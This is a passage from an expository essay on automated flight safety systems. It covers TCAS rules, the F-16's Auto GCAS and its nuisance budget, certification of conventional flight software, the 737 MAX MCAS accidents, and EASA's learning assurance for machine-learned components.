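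ICAO then tightened the rule. In August 2002 it asked states to urgently stress the importance of following resolution advisories, and its council approved amended procedures that took effect in 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The ban on opposite manoeuvres matters even when a pilot has a good reason not to follow the advisory, because the other aircraft may already be moving in the complementary direction.

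Pilots may depart from an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over an advisory. The amended text also keeps the clause about best judgement, so an advisory takes precedence over the controller's instructions but not, formally, over the captain's authority.

The practical reason for this order is that TCAS coordinates its advice between the two aircraft, whereas a controller does not know about an advisory until a pilot reports it. After that report, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew reported its advisory 23 seconds after first receiving one to descend and 13 seconds before the collision. In 2003 ICAO planned to study equipment that would send advisories to controllers automatically.

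The same conflict between a controller's instruction and an advisory had already occurred over Japan in January 2001, when a crew manoeuvred against the advisory. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes the near-collision between two wide-bodied aircraft, in which passengers and crew were injured. The investigation report appeared on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

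Since then, pilots have not always complied. In 2015 EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft had come closer than the rules allow. Seven fell into the most serious category, and in two of these a crew had failed to follow a resolution advisory. These two cases show that a clear rule cannot guarantee the right response, though the sample contained only serious events and so cannot show how often crews disobey.

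### Why the F-16 system does not wait for the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, attributes about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions.

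In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain why warnings had not solved the problem. Pilots switch the equipment off when it gives frequent nuisance warnings, and a disoriented pilot may misread a warning or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre. A Pentagon safety council concluded in 2005–06 that the rate of these accidents had not changed despite the many warning systems added, and that fighters could meet the department's target of halving accidents only with an automatic system.

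Auto GCAS uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. It projects the aircraft's path across the map, builds a profile of the ground nearby and compares the two. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft to level the wings and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the normal force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed. Defence Blog, a military news site, notes that the system needs no pilot action but that the pilot can override it.

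The first version of the system, which engineers began developing in 1984, used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground below. It covered only part of the range of speeds and manoeuvres that an F-16 can fly. Versions developed between 1990 and 1992 made an important improvement by using a terrain map, which also includes ridges ahead of the aircraft. The system doesn't need a camera to detect mountains at night, but it does need an accurate map and the aircraft's correct position.

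Auto GCAS always flies the same basic manoeuvre, so it is closer to automation than to autonomy. Its main decision is when to act, and the developers put much of their effort into getting the timing right.

### The ranked principles and the nuisance budget

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give the system's design principles in order of priority:

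1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its purpose, preventing crashes into the ground, last among their priorities because pilots troubled by false alarms can turn the system off, which leaves them unprotected. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the types of accident seen in the past, and accepted that some accidents would still happen.

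The developers ran flight tests in 1997, with Sweden's help, to find out what pilots would tolerate. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Earlier research had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but these tests showed that time was a better measure. Pilots accepted a strong recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground.

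The nuisance budget is the interval between the point where pilots stop judging a recovery premature and the last point at which it would still work. A simple calculation shows why time is a better measure than height. Suppose an aircraft is diving towards flat ground with its wings already level. If it flies at speed V, descends at angle γ and immediately pulls n times the force of gravity, it loses a height of approximately

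h = V²(1 − cos γ)/[(n − 1)g],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. One g of the pull only supports the aircraft's weight, which is why the formula contains n − 1. The table uses an invented speed of 250 metres per second, invented dive angles and the real values of 5 g and 1.5 seconds.

| | 20° dive | 5° dive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rate of descent | 86 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Height lost during the recovery | 96 m | 6 m |
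| Height lost in the 1.5 seconds before it | 128 m | 33 m |
| Height at which pilots start to accept a recovery | 224 m | 39 m |

The same 1.5 seconds works for both dives. A fixed trigger at 224 metres would suit the steep dive but interrupt the shallow one about 8.5 seconds too early, while one at 39 metres would be too late to save the aircraft in the steep dive.

The 1.5 seconds must also cover errors in the system's information. Niedober and colleagues describe it as the error budget for the whole algorithm, including the sensors, the terrain map and the predicted recovery. If the map and navigation system together made the ground seem 40 metres lower than it is (another invented figure), allowing for that error would take about 0.5 seconds in the steep dive but about 1.8 seconds in the shallow dive, which exceeds the budget. The designers would then have to start the recovery earlier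 than pilots find acceptable, improve the map, or accept that the system might fail in that case. Given their ranking, they would accept the failure rather than disturb pilots, although a better map would avoid the choice.

### What test pilots trusted and distrusted

After an online survey, Lyons, Ho and their colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS. The absence of false alarms raised the pilots' trust most. They also trusted the system because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because it flew a manoeuvre they would have used themselves.

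In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues analysed the same group and found that influences outside the cockpit also affected trust. Some pilots trusted Auto GCAS before flying it because they respected its engineers. They were also more willing to trust new technology when a fellow pilot presented it. Trust suffered from gossip that the system had failed on an aircraft that crashed, although that aircraft did not have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had used a different system. Others thought it would be useful for their colleagues but not for themselves, which could lead to disuse.

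Most of the pilots, and 80% of the engineers whom Niedober and colleagues surveyed, were comfortable with a system that acts first and tells the human afterwards, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. The pilots' answer is striking because fighter pilots value their independence, but these pilots had unusually long experience with the system. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots' involvement in testing it may also have biased them in its favour.

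Eleven pilots plotted how their trust in the system had changed against what they thought it could do. They generally began by trusting it too little and ended slightly below the line that represented ideal calibration. This is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it appears, because the graph used the pilots' own opinions of the system's capability, and a pilot whose opinion was wrong could still land exactly on the line.

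### The cue that might encourage lower flying

Before Auto GCAS acts, two chevrons appear on opposite sides of the pilot's head-up display and move towards each other. They meet when 1.5 seconds remain, and the recovery begins. This lets pilots anticipate the manoeuvre or make their own first, and the interviewed pilots said the cue helped.

The Auto GCAS chevrons show a pilot how close the aircraft is to the limit. A pilot could use them to fly lower or more aggressively, although the system's design assumes that people will fly as they did before. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably because of it. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

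These interviews identify a plausible form of misuse but cannot show how common it is. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare the altitudes pilots fly with and without the chevrons.

The programme's own publicity may have increased the risk that pilots would treat Auto GCAS as a combat tool, which was the researchers' main worry about misuse. Supporters presented the system as an improvement to both safety and combat performance because combat equipment tends to attract funding before safety equipment, and some decision makers still believed that good pilots do not crash.

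Test pilots' responses could not show how pilots in ordinary squadrons would respond. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a four-year field study of operational pilots, which included a large survey released in April 2015 and visits to F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. The researchers wanted to follow how trust developed in service and to record pilots' concerns as they arose. By the time of the survey, pilots could draw on press reports as well as their own flying. Reports in February 2015 had credited Auto GCAS with saving its first F-16, in Syria.

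Such reports matter because few pilots will ever need the system, so most get little direct evidence that it would work. They can, however, see whether it interrupts normal flying. Nuisance activations may be the only ones most pilots ever experience, which is a practical reason to rank the avoidance of interference above protection.

### The record in service

Testing gave the Air Force good reason to trust Auto GCAS before fielding it. By the end of testing in autumn 2010, Air Combat Command had counted 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights, with no failures. The Air Force integrated the system into its F-16 fleet in September 2014 and had installed it on more than 600 aircraft by 2016.

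Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how a pilot from an allied nation lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre in an F-16 on 5 May 2016. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. A warning would have been useless because nobody in the cockpit could have acted on it.

The system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020, the date of its last confirmed save, according to AFRL. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a higher count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Before fielding the system, the Air Force expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, DefenceTalk reported. On either count, it has already saved more people than expected.

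A count of saves, however, leaves out unnecessary recoveries, flights on which pilots switched the system off, and any change in how low they flew. Its strength is that each save is a specific event in which a working aircraft was about to hit the ground. AFRL's fighter specialist Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot, went further and said Auto GCAS had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that carry it.

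The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and the system remains in use on the F-16. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining its components at Holloman Air Force Base in March 2026.

AFRL has also developed a version that avoids other aircraft as well as the ground, and it flew successfully in 2017. Unlike mapped terrain, another fighter can turn at any moment, so the aircraft must exchange their positions and movements in real time. When AFRL described the programme after the 2020 save, the algorithms were ready but no suitable encrypted data link was available. The Pentagon projected that the combined system would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots across the F-16 and F-35 fleets by 2040.

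### A version for light aircraft

Light aircraft could also benefit from automatic recovery. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that such systems could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in general aviation, which consists largely of small private aircraft. That would save about 110 lives a year in the United States.

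A light aircraft cannot copy the F-16's manoeuvre because certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. At the same speed and dive angle, a 2 g recovery loses four times as much height as a 5 g one. Light aircraft fly more slowly, which reduces the loss, but a gentle recovery still has to begin earlier and is more likely to annoy the pilot. NASA's software therefore evaluates turns to the left and right as well as a straight climb, so it can wait longer before acting if one direction is still clear.

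*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes FAA-sponsored flight tests of automatic ground collision avoidance. The team connected NASA's software to a commercial autopilot and an automatic throttle, and flew 53 sorties totalling 61.3 hours. The aircraft avoided terrain in recreations of real accidents, with few nuisance activations, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. The proposed design would let the pilot disconnect the system and take manual control immediately.

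In a much larger test, again for the FAA, Hook and colleagues simulated a Cessna 172 under more than 60,000 combinations of conditions, and a version of the software prevented 98.45% of collisions. Right-turning escapes succeeded 98.78% of the time, compared with 96.61% for left-turning ones, and the software predicted the aircraft's path less accurately in left turns. Many of the failures began at very low speed in steep mountains, where almost any recovery is difficult.

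The software did much worse at avoiding nuisance activations. The team tested it on more than 3,000 hours of recorded Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys airport in California. On 34.05% of the flights it would have intervened unnecessarily at least once, mostly close to an airport. Practice landings were a problem because a pilot descending to touch down and take off again briefly looks like one about to crash. The team had to estimate bank and pitch from position data, and inaccurate altitude records caused some of the false activations. Even so, a system that often interrupts landings would fail the F-16's second principle despite its excellent protection.

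It could also fail the first, since an unexpected manoeuvre near a runway can be dangerous. Let b be the chance that a flight would otherwise hit the ground, p the share of those collisions that the system prevents, a the share of flights with an unneeded activation, and q the chance that such a flight then crashes because of it. The system prevents more crashes than it causes only if

aq < pb.

Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in 100,000 would otherwise hit the ground. With the measured values of p and a, the system does more good than harm only if q is below about one in 35,000. If better software reduced unneeded activations to 1% of flights, q could be as high as one in 1,000. Reducing unneeded activations therefore makes the system safer as well as less irritating.

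A system that caused as much harm as it prevented would not satisfy a regulator, or many pilots, because the people it harmed would have been safe without it. LeClair and colleagues also warn that flawed safety equipment could erode public trust in both regulators and industry. They nevertheless argue that the FAA should weigh a small risk of causing a collision against the larger risk that the system removes, as the agency already does for TCAS.

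### Garmin's emergency landing system

LeClair and colleagues support this argument with Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a system already certified for light aircraft, which takes over the rest of a flight and lands the aircraft without the pilot. It is given much more control than Auto GCAS, which takes over for only a few seconds. Yet this is easier to justify in some respects, because a passenger whose pilot has collapsed has no good alternative.

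Their proposal assumes that regulators will treat automatic ground collision avoidance similarly. Regulators could accept less redundancy than they normally require of an autopilot, because a catastrophe is likely if nothing intervenes. The comparison holds when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, but it is weaker the rest of the time, because ground collision avoidance monitors every flight and may take control from a healthy pilot who is landing normally. An emergency landing system has far fewer chances to make that mistake if it activates only when the pilot can no longer fly. Autoland's certification is therefore a good precedent for letting a machine act in an emergency, but the designers of a collision avoidance system still have to show that it can distinguish an emergency from normal flight.

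## How conventional flight software is certified

Software that moves an airliner's controls on every flight can cause a crash by itself, whereas an emergency system can be worth having even if it sometimes fails to act. Regulators therefore want strong evidence that the control software is safe before the aircraft carries passengers. Most of that evidence comes from analysing the design and checking how engineers developed the software, because no test programme could last long enough to measure the failure rates regulators ask for.

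### From a hazard to a certificate

In the United States, the central safety rule for an airliner's systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way to comply with it, though manufacturers may propose others. The process starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list what each system does and work out what would happen to the aircraft and the people on board if each function stopped or malfunctioned. They then place each failure condition in one of five classes, which determines how often it is allowed to occur.

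| Class | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---:|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, a less efficient crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, an overloaded crew, death or serious injury for a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
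| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers must show both that a catastrophic condition is sufficiently improbable and that no single failure can cause it, however unlikely that failure is. Airliners therefore carry duplicate parts, but the FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables both sensors, such as icing, the pair will fail about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times more often than the limit allows.

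A backup that has failed without anyone noticing gives no protection either. One method the FAA accepts for limiting such hidden failures is to keep the failure rate, multiplied by the time the failure could go undetected, at or below 1/1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need checking at least every 100 hours.

Engineers usually cannot excuse an unreliable landing system by arguing that thick fog is rare. If they design an aircraft to land in the very poor visibility known as Category III, their calculations should assume that it will meet those conditions.

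### Where one in a billion came from

The limit for catastrophic conditions goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's history, British regulators in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such hazards should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check it against that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

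(10⁻⁶ × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The famous figure is therefore a share of a risk budget, and it depends on a guess about how many ways an airliner can fail. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, but it does not treat the figure as a target accident rate. It also rejects a calculation that meets the limit if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Rules for developing the software

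Calculations of this kind suit parts that wear out or break. Software does neither, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A program's faults are present from the start, and it fails whenever an input exposes one. Running a second copy of the same program gives no protection, because both copies will fail on the same input.

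Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences. Manufacturers commonly follow the industry standards ARP4754 for the aircraft and its systems and DO-178C for software.

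DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. A higher level requires more checks, and people other than the developer must carry out more of them. Level A software has passed the most demanding checks, but the levels do not measure reliability, and nobody has shown that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

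Much of the work is tracing requirements. For example, a program may be allowed to push an aircraft's nose down only when the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, link each of those to the code that implements it, and link the requirements to tests. Tracing the links in both directions can reveal requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

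At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For this program four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn. Testing every combination would take eight, and the difference grows quickly as conditions are added.

These checks can show that the code meets its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. None of the four tests would reveal, for example, that one sensor is not enough to measure the angle reliably. ARP4754 addresses this problem by having engineers validate that the requirements are complete and correct. Tracing also requires someone to have written down what the software should do, which is a problem for learned components.

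Finally, the regulator must find that the design complies with the rules. The FAA does not examine everything itself, and can authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf under its Organization Designation Authorization programme.

### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need a run so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

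e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For a rate of one in a billion, T is 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log that many hours, and they would have to do so without the failure occurring. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly, any change to the software would restart the count, because the earlier hours were flown with different software.

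Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving continuously at an average of 25 miles per hour. If the cars instead caused deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

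At 25 miles per hour, the road figure is one death in about 3.7 million hours of driving. The airliner limit is roughly 270 times lower, but it applies to a single failure condition, while the road figure includes every death.

Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, with ten copies on test, the first failure would take an average of about 114,000 years to appear. They then examined several possible shortcuts.

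One approach is to predict reliability from the rate at which a program improves. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

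Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program received one input a month and processed it in a tenth of a second, testers could expect to finish in 16 days. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testers can save little time this way.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and choose between their outputs by majority vote, as designers do with duplicate hardware. If the versions fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives a very low combined rate. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish this independence at the failure rates in question, so the approach still relies on an untestable claim.

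Littlewood similarly found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that science can justify only relatively modest claims about software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

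All these calculations treat the system as a black box. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a safety engineers' mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, so the post asks instead how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence that developers already have. This question is more realistic and closer to how regulators approach aircraft, but the answer depends heavily on the earlier confidence, which has to come from the design and how engineers developed it.

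A NASA web page that Butler maintained concludes that developers of life-critical systems must use the most rigorous approach available, because nobody can measure a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The approach it recommends is formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a design meets its specification. The advice is sensible, but following it does not establish that a system fails that rarely.

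### What MCAS did with one faulty sensor

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat differently on the wing, which tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier models.

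The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the inquiries into both MAX crashes. Its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how the original MCAS worked. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore trigger it repeatedly.

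On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time but did not fully reverse the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, cut power to the stabiliser's motor, trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed.

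On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59° higher than the right. The flight data suggest that this crew also cut power to the motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it level. The data also suggest that the motor had power again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

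### What the safety assessment assumed

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and had classed this failure as "major". The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so the classification permitted a design in which one bad sensor could trigger MCAS. It also allowed the failure to happen about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

The classification depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Boeing told the NTSB it had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would trim away the extra force on the controls immediately and would follow the memorised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA rules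 and guidance.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement. On the real flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator sessions therefore did not test whether pilots would identify the moving stabiliser as the main problem among several alarms.

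Safety depended heavily on the pilots. If the fault occurred once in 100,000 hours, the highest rate allowed for a major condition, crews would have to recover in all but one case in 10,000 to keep crashes below one in a billion hours. The NTSB describes three flights on which the fault occurred, and two of them crashed. Investigators know about these flights because of the accidents, so the flights cannot give a reliable rate of crew failure, but they make a rate as low as one in 10,000 hard to believe.

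When the NTSB issued its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said there was a gap between the assumptions behind the certification and what the crews had experienced. The board did not analyse the pilots' actions. It was concerned that manufacturers were still using the same assumptions to certify other aircraft.

### How delegated oversight missed it

After the second crash, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. According to the NTSB, Boeing decided in March 2016 to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots then reassessed the hazard in a simulator,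 and its classification stayed the same. The panel found that Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments or adequately review its assumptions as the design evolved.

The FAA had delegated a high proportion of the approvals to Boeing's authorised employees. Most aviation authorities delegate approvals, and the panel did not object to the practice itself. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technologies. The panel also heard of signs that Boeing's authorised employees had been under undue pressure.

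Information about MCAS was also scattered across many documents, and none of those sent to the FAA evaluated it as a complete function. Because MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual, the FAA board responsible for pilot training did not fully understand it and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

The age of the design also contributed. The MAX was a modification of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to reassess only the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects.

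### What changed afterwards

In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. Boeing's new software compares both sensors and acts only once each time they detect a high angle. The FAA also set up an independent board of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesign.

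The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. The FAA must now approve the employees whom manufacturers choose to act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. The act also required new airliner designs to have alerting systems that help crews prioritise warnings. In December 2022, Congress exempted designs whose applications predated the act, including the two MAX variants then awaiting approval.

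In 2024 guidance implementing another part of the law, the FAA asks manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. If a design relies on the crew to handle a failure, the manufacturer should verify that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Specialists may need to confirm this in a simulator or in flight.

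The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, which may be the least certain figure in a safety assessment. A manufacturer may instead assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating such probabilities and that the alternatives were not very satisfactory. The NTSB recommended in 2019 that the FAA develop better methods.

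### Whether a good process makes a safe aircraft

Critics of process standards argue that meeting them shows that a manufacturer was diligent, not that its software is safe. A manufacturer can trace every requirement, pass every test and still build the wrong thing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly said that as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, complying with every regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

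The MAX is ambiguous evidence for this criticism. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754, but the panel found areas where its processes could meet the standard's objectives more robustly. Defenders of the standard can fairly say that more careful work would have caught the growing power of MCAS. But Boeing's assumptions about pilots matched official guidance, so a manufacturer that followed the process faithfully could have made them too.

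The main reply to the critics is the safety record of airliners in service. The FAA has kept its probability limits unchanged since Concorde because it still considers that record acceptable. Even while investigating the MAX, the panel said certification had played a major part in an exemplary safety record. Over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had been killed on US airlines in more than ten years.

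If we assume for illustration that flights average two hours, that is one fatal crash in 5 to 6 million flight hours. If system failures still cause a tenth of these crashes, as the British regulators estimated, they cause one in 50 to 60 million hours, well within the original budget of one in 10 million. The record is therefore long enough to check the total, but not to confirm that any particular failure condition occurs less than once in a billion hours. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to this record, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the software standards.

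The more closely a new system resembles the systems that produced the record, the better the record is as evidence for it. MCAS seemed to resemble them closely because it extended an existing trim system on a long-established aircraft. According to the panel, Boeing reused data, architecture and assumptions from an earlier configuration without examining closely enough whether they suited the new one.

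## Certifying software that learns from data

Airliners achieved their safety record with software that people wrote line by line. A learned component gets its behaviour from training instead. Engineers show a model many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the right answers. The finished model may work very well, but nobody has written down how it produces those outputs.

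In one kind of system that helps pilots land, a camera films the approach, a neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each picture, and ordinary software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, studied a visual landing system with the Swiss company Daedalean, then included one among the use cases in its 2024 guidance on machine learning.

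### What training breaks

Under the conventional rules, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it, such as the line that checks whether the flaps are up. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA about a planned standard for machine learning, explains that this no longer works because the machine develops the detailed design itself, and people cannot trace that design directly to what the system is meant to do. Engineers cannot pick out the weights that recognise a runway, for example, because almost all of the weights contribute to every answer.

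The requirement is also harder to write, because an instruction to mark the corners of the runway leaves out what a runway looks like in heavy rain or with tyre marks across its threshold. In practice, the labelled example images specify most of what the network should do.

Code coverage also shows little about how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero, so one picture exercises nearly every line. In a network with 300 neurons (the small calculations that make up the model), a few dozen pictures might switch each neuron on and off at least once. But the neurons could in principle form 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, and those pictures would test only a few dozen of them.

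Finally, good test results hold only for inputs like those tested. Conventional software can also fail on an unexpected input, but an engineer can usually predict what it will do by reading the code. The main way to find out what a neural network will do with an input is to run it.

### Defining the conditions and the data

EASA replaces the missing checks with learning assurance, planned work to find and correct errors in the data and the training. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA draws learning assurance as a W, or two Vs in a row. The first goes down through the data to the training and back up to verifying the trained model. The second goes down to installing the model on the aircraft's computer and up to testing it there.

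The engineers start with the operational design domain. For the runway network, this would include the distance to the runway, the angle of approach, the light, the weather, and camera properties such as blur and contrast. The network's domain can be narrower than the aircraft's. If the network performs badly in snow, the engineers can exclude it, but the system must then detect snow and stop offering guidance.

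Deciding what belongs in the domain is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method and applies it to airborne collision avoidance. The resulting domain was more detailed than those from previous attempts, but the added detail helps only if it includes the conditions that cause failures.

Engineers next set requirements for the data. They must know where each picture came from, how accurate its labels are and whether anything has corrupted it. They must also show that the pictures cover the whole domain and reflect how often each condition occurs. EASA warns that errors can come from the people who label pictures, from relying on a single source, and from using different cameras in development and in service.

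Engineers can check coverage by dividing the domain into cells and counting the pictures in each. Suppose the runway network's domain has eight parameters, each divided into five ranges. That makes 5⁸ = 390,625 cells, so even ten pictures per cell would require almost four million. EASA asks engineers to evaluate the model's performance on all pairs of parameters, which here means 28 pairs with 25 combinations each, or only 700 in total. But a network could pass on every pair and still fail when low sun, a wet runway and a shallow approach occur together.

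The Machine Learning Application Approval project, which EASA managed for the European Commission, studied data coverage, performance on new inputs and robustness. The agency's guidance draws on the project's conclusion that engineers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and extensive expert judgement.

### Training and testing the model

Engineers divide the pictures into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They train the network on the first, compare versions of it on the second, and keep the third for the final check. If they change the network after seeing the test results, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

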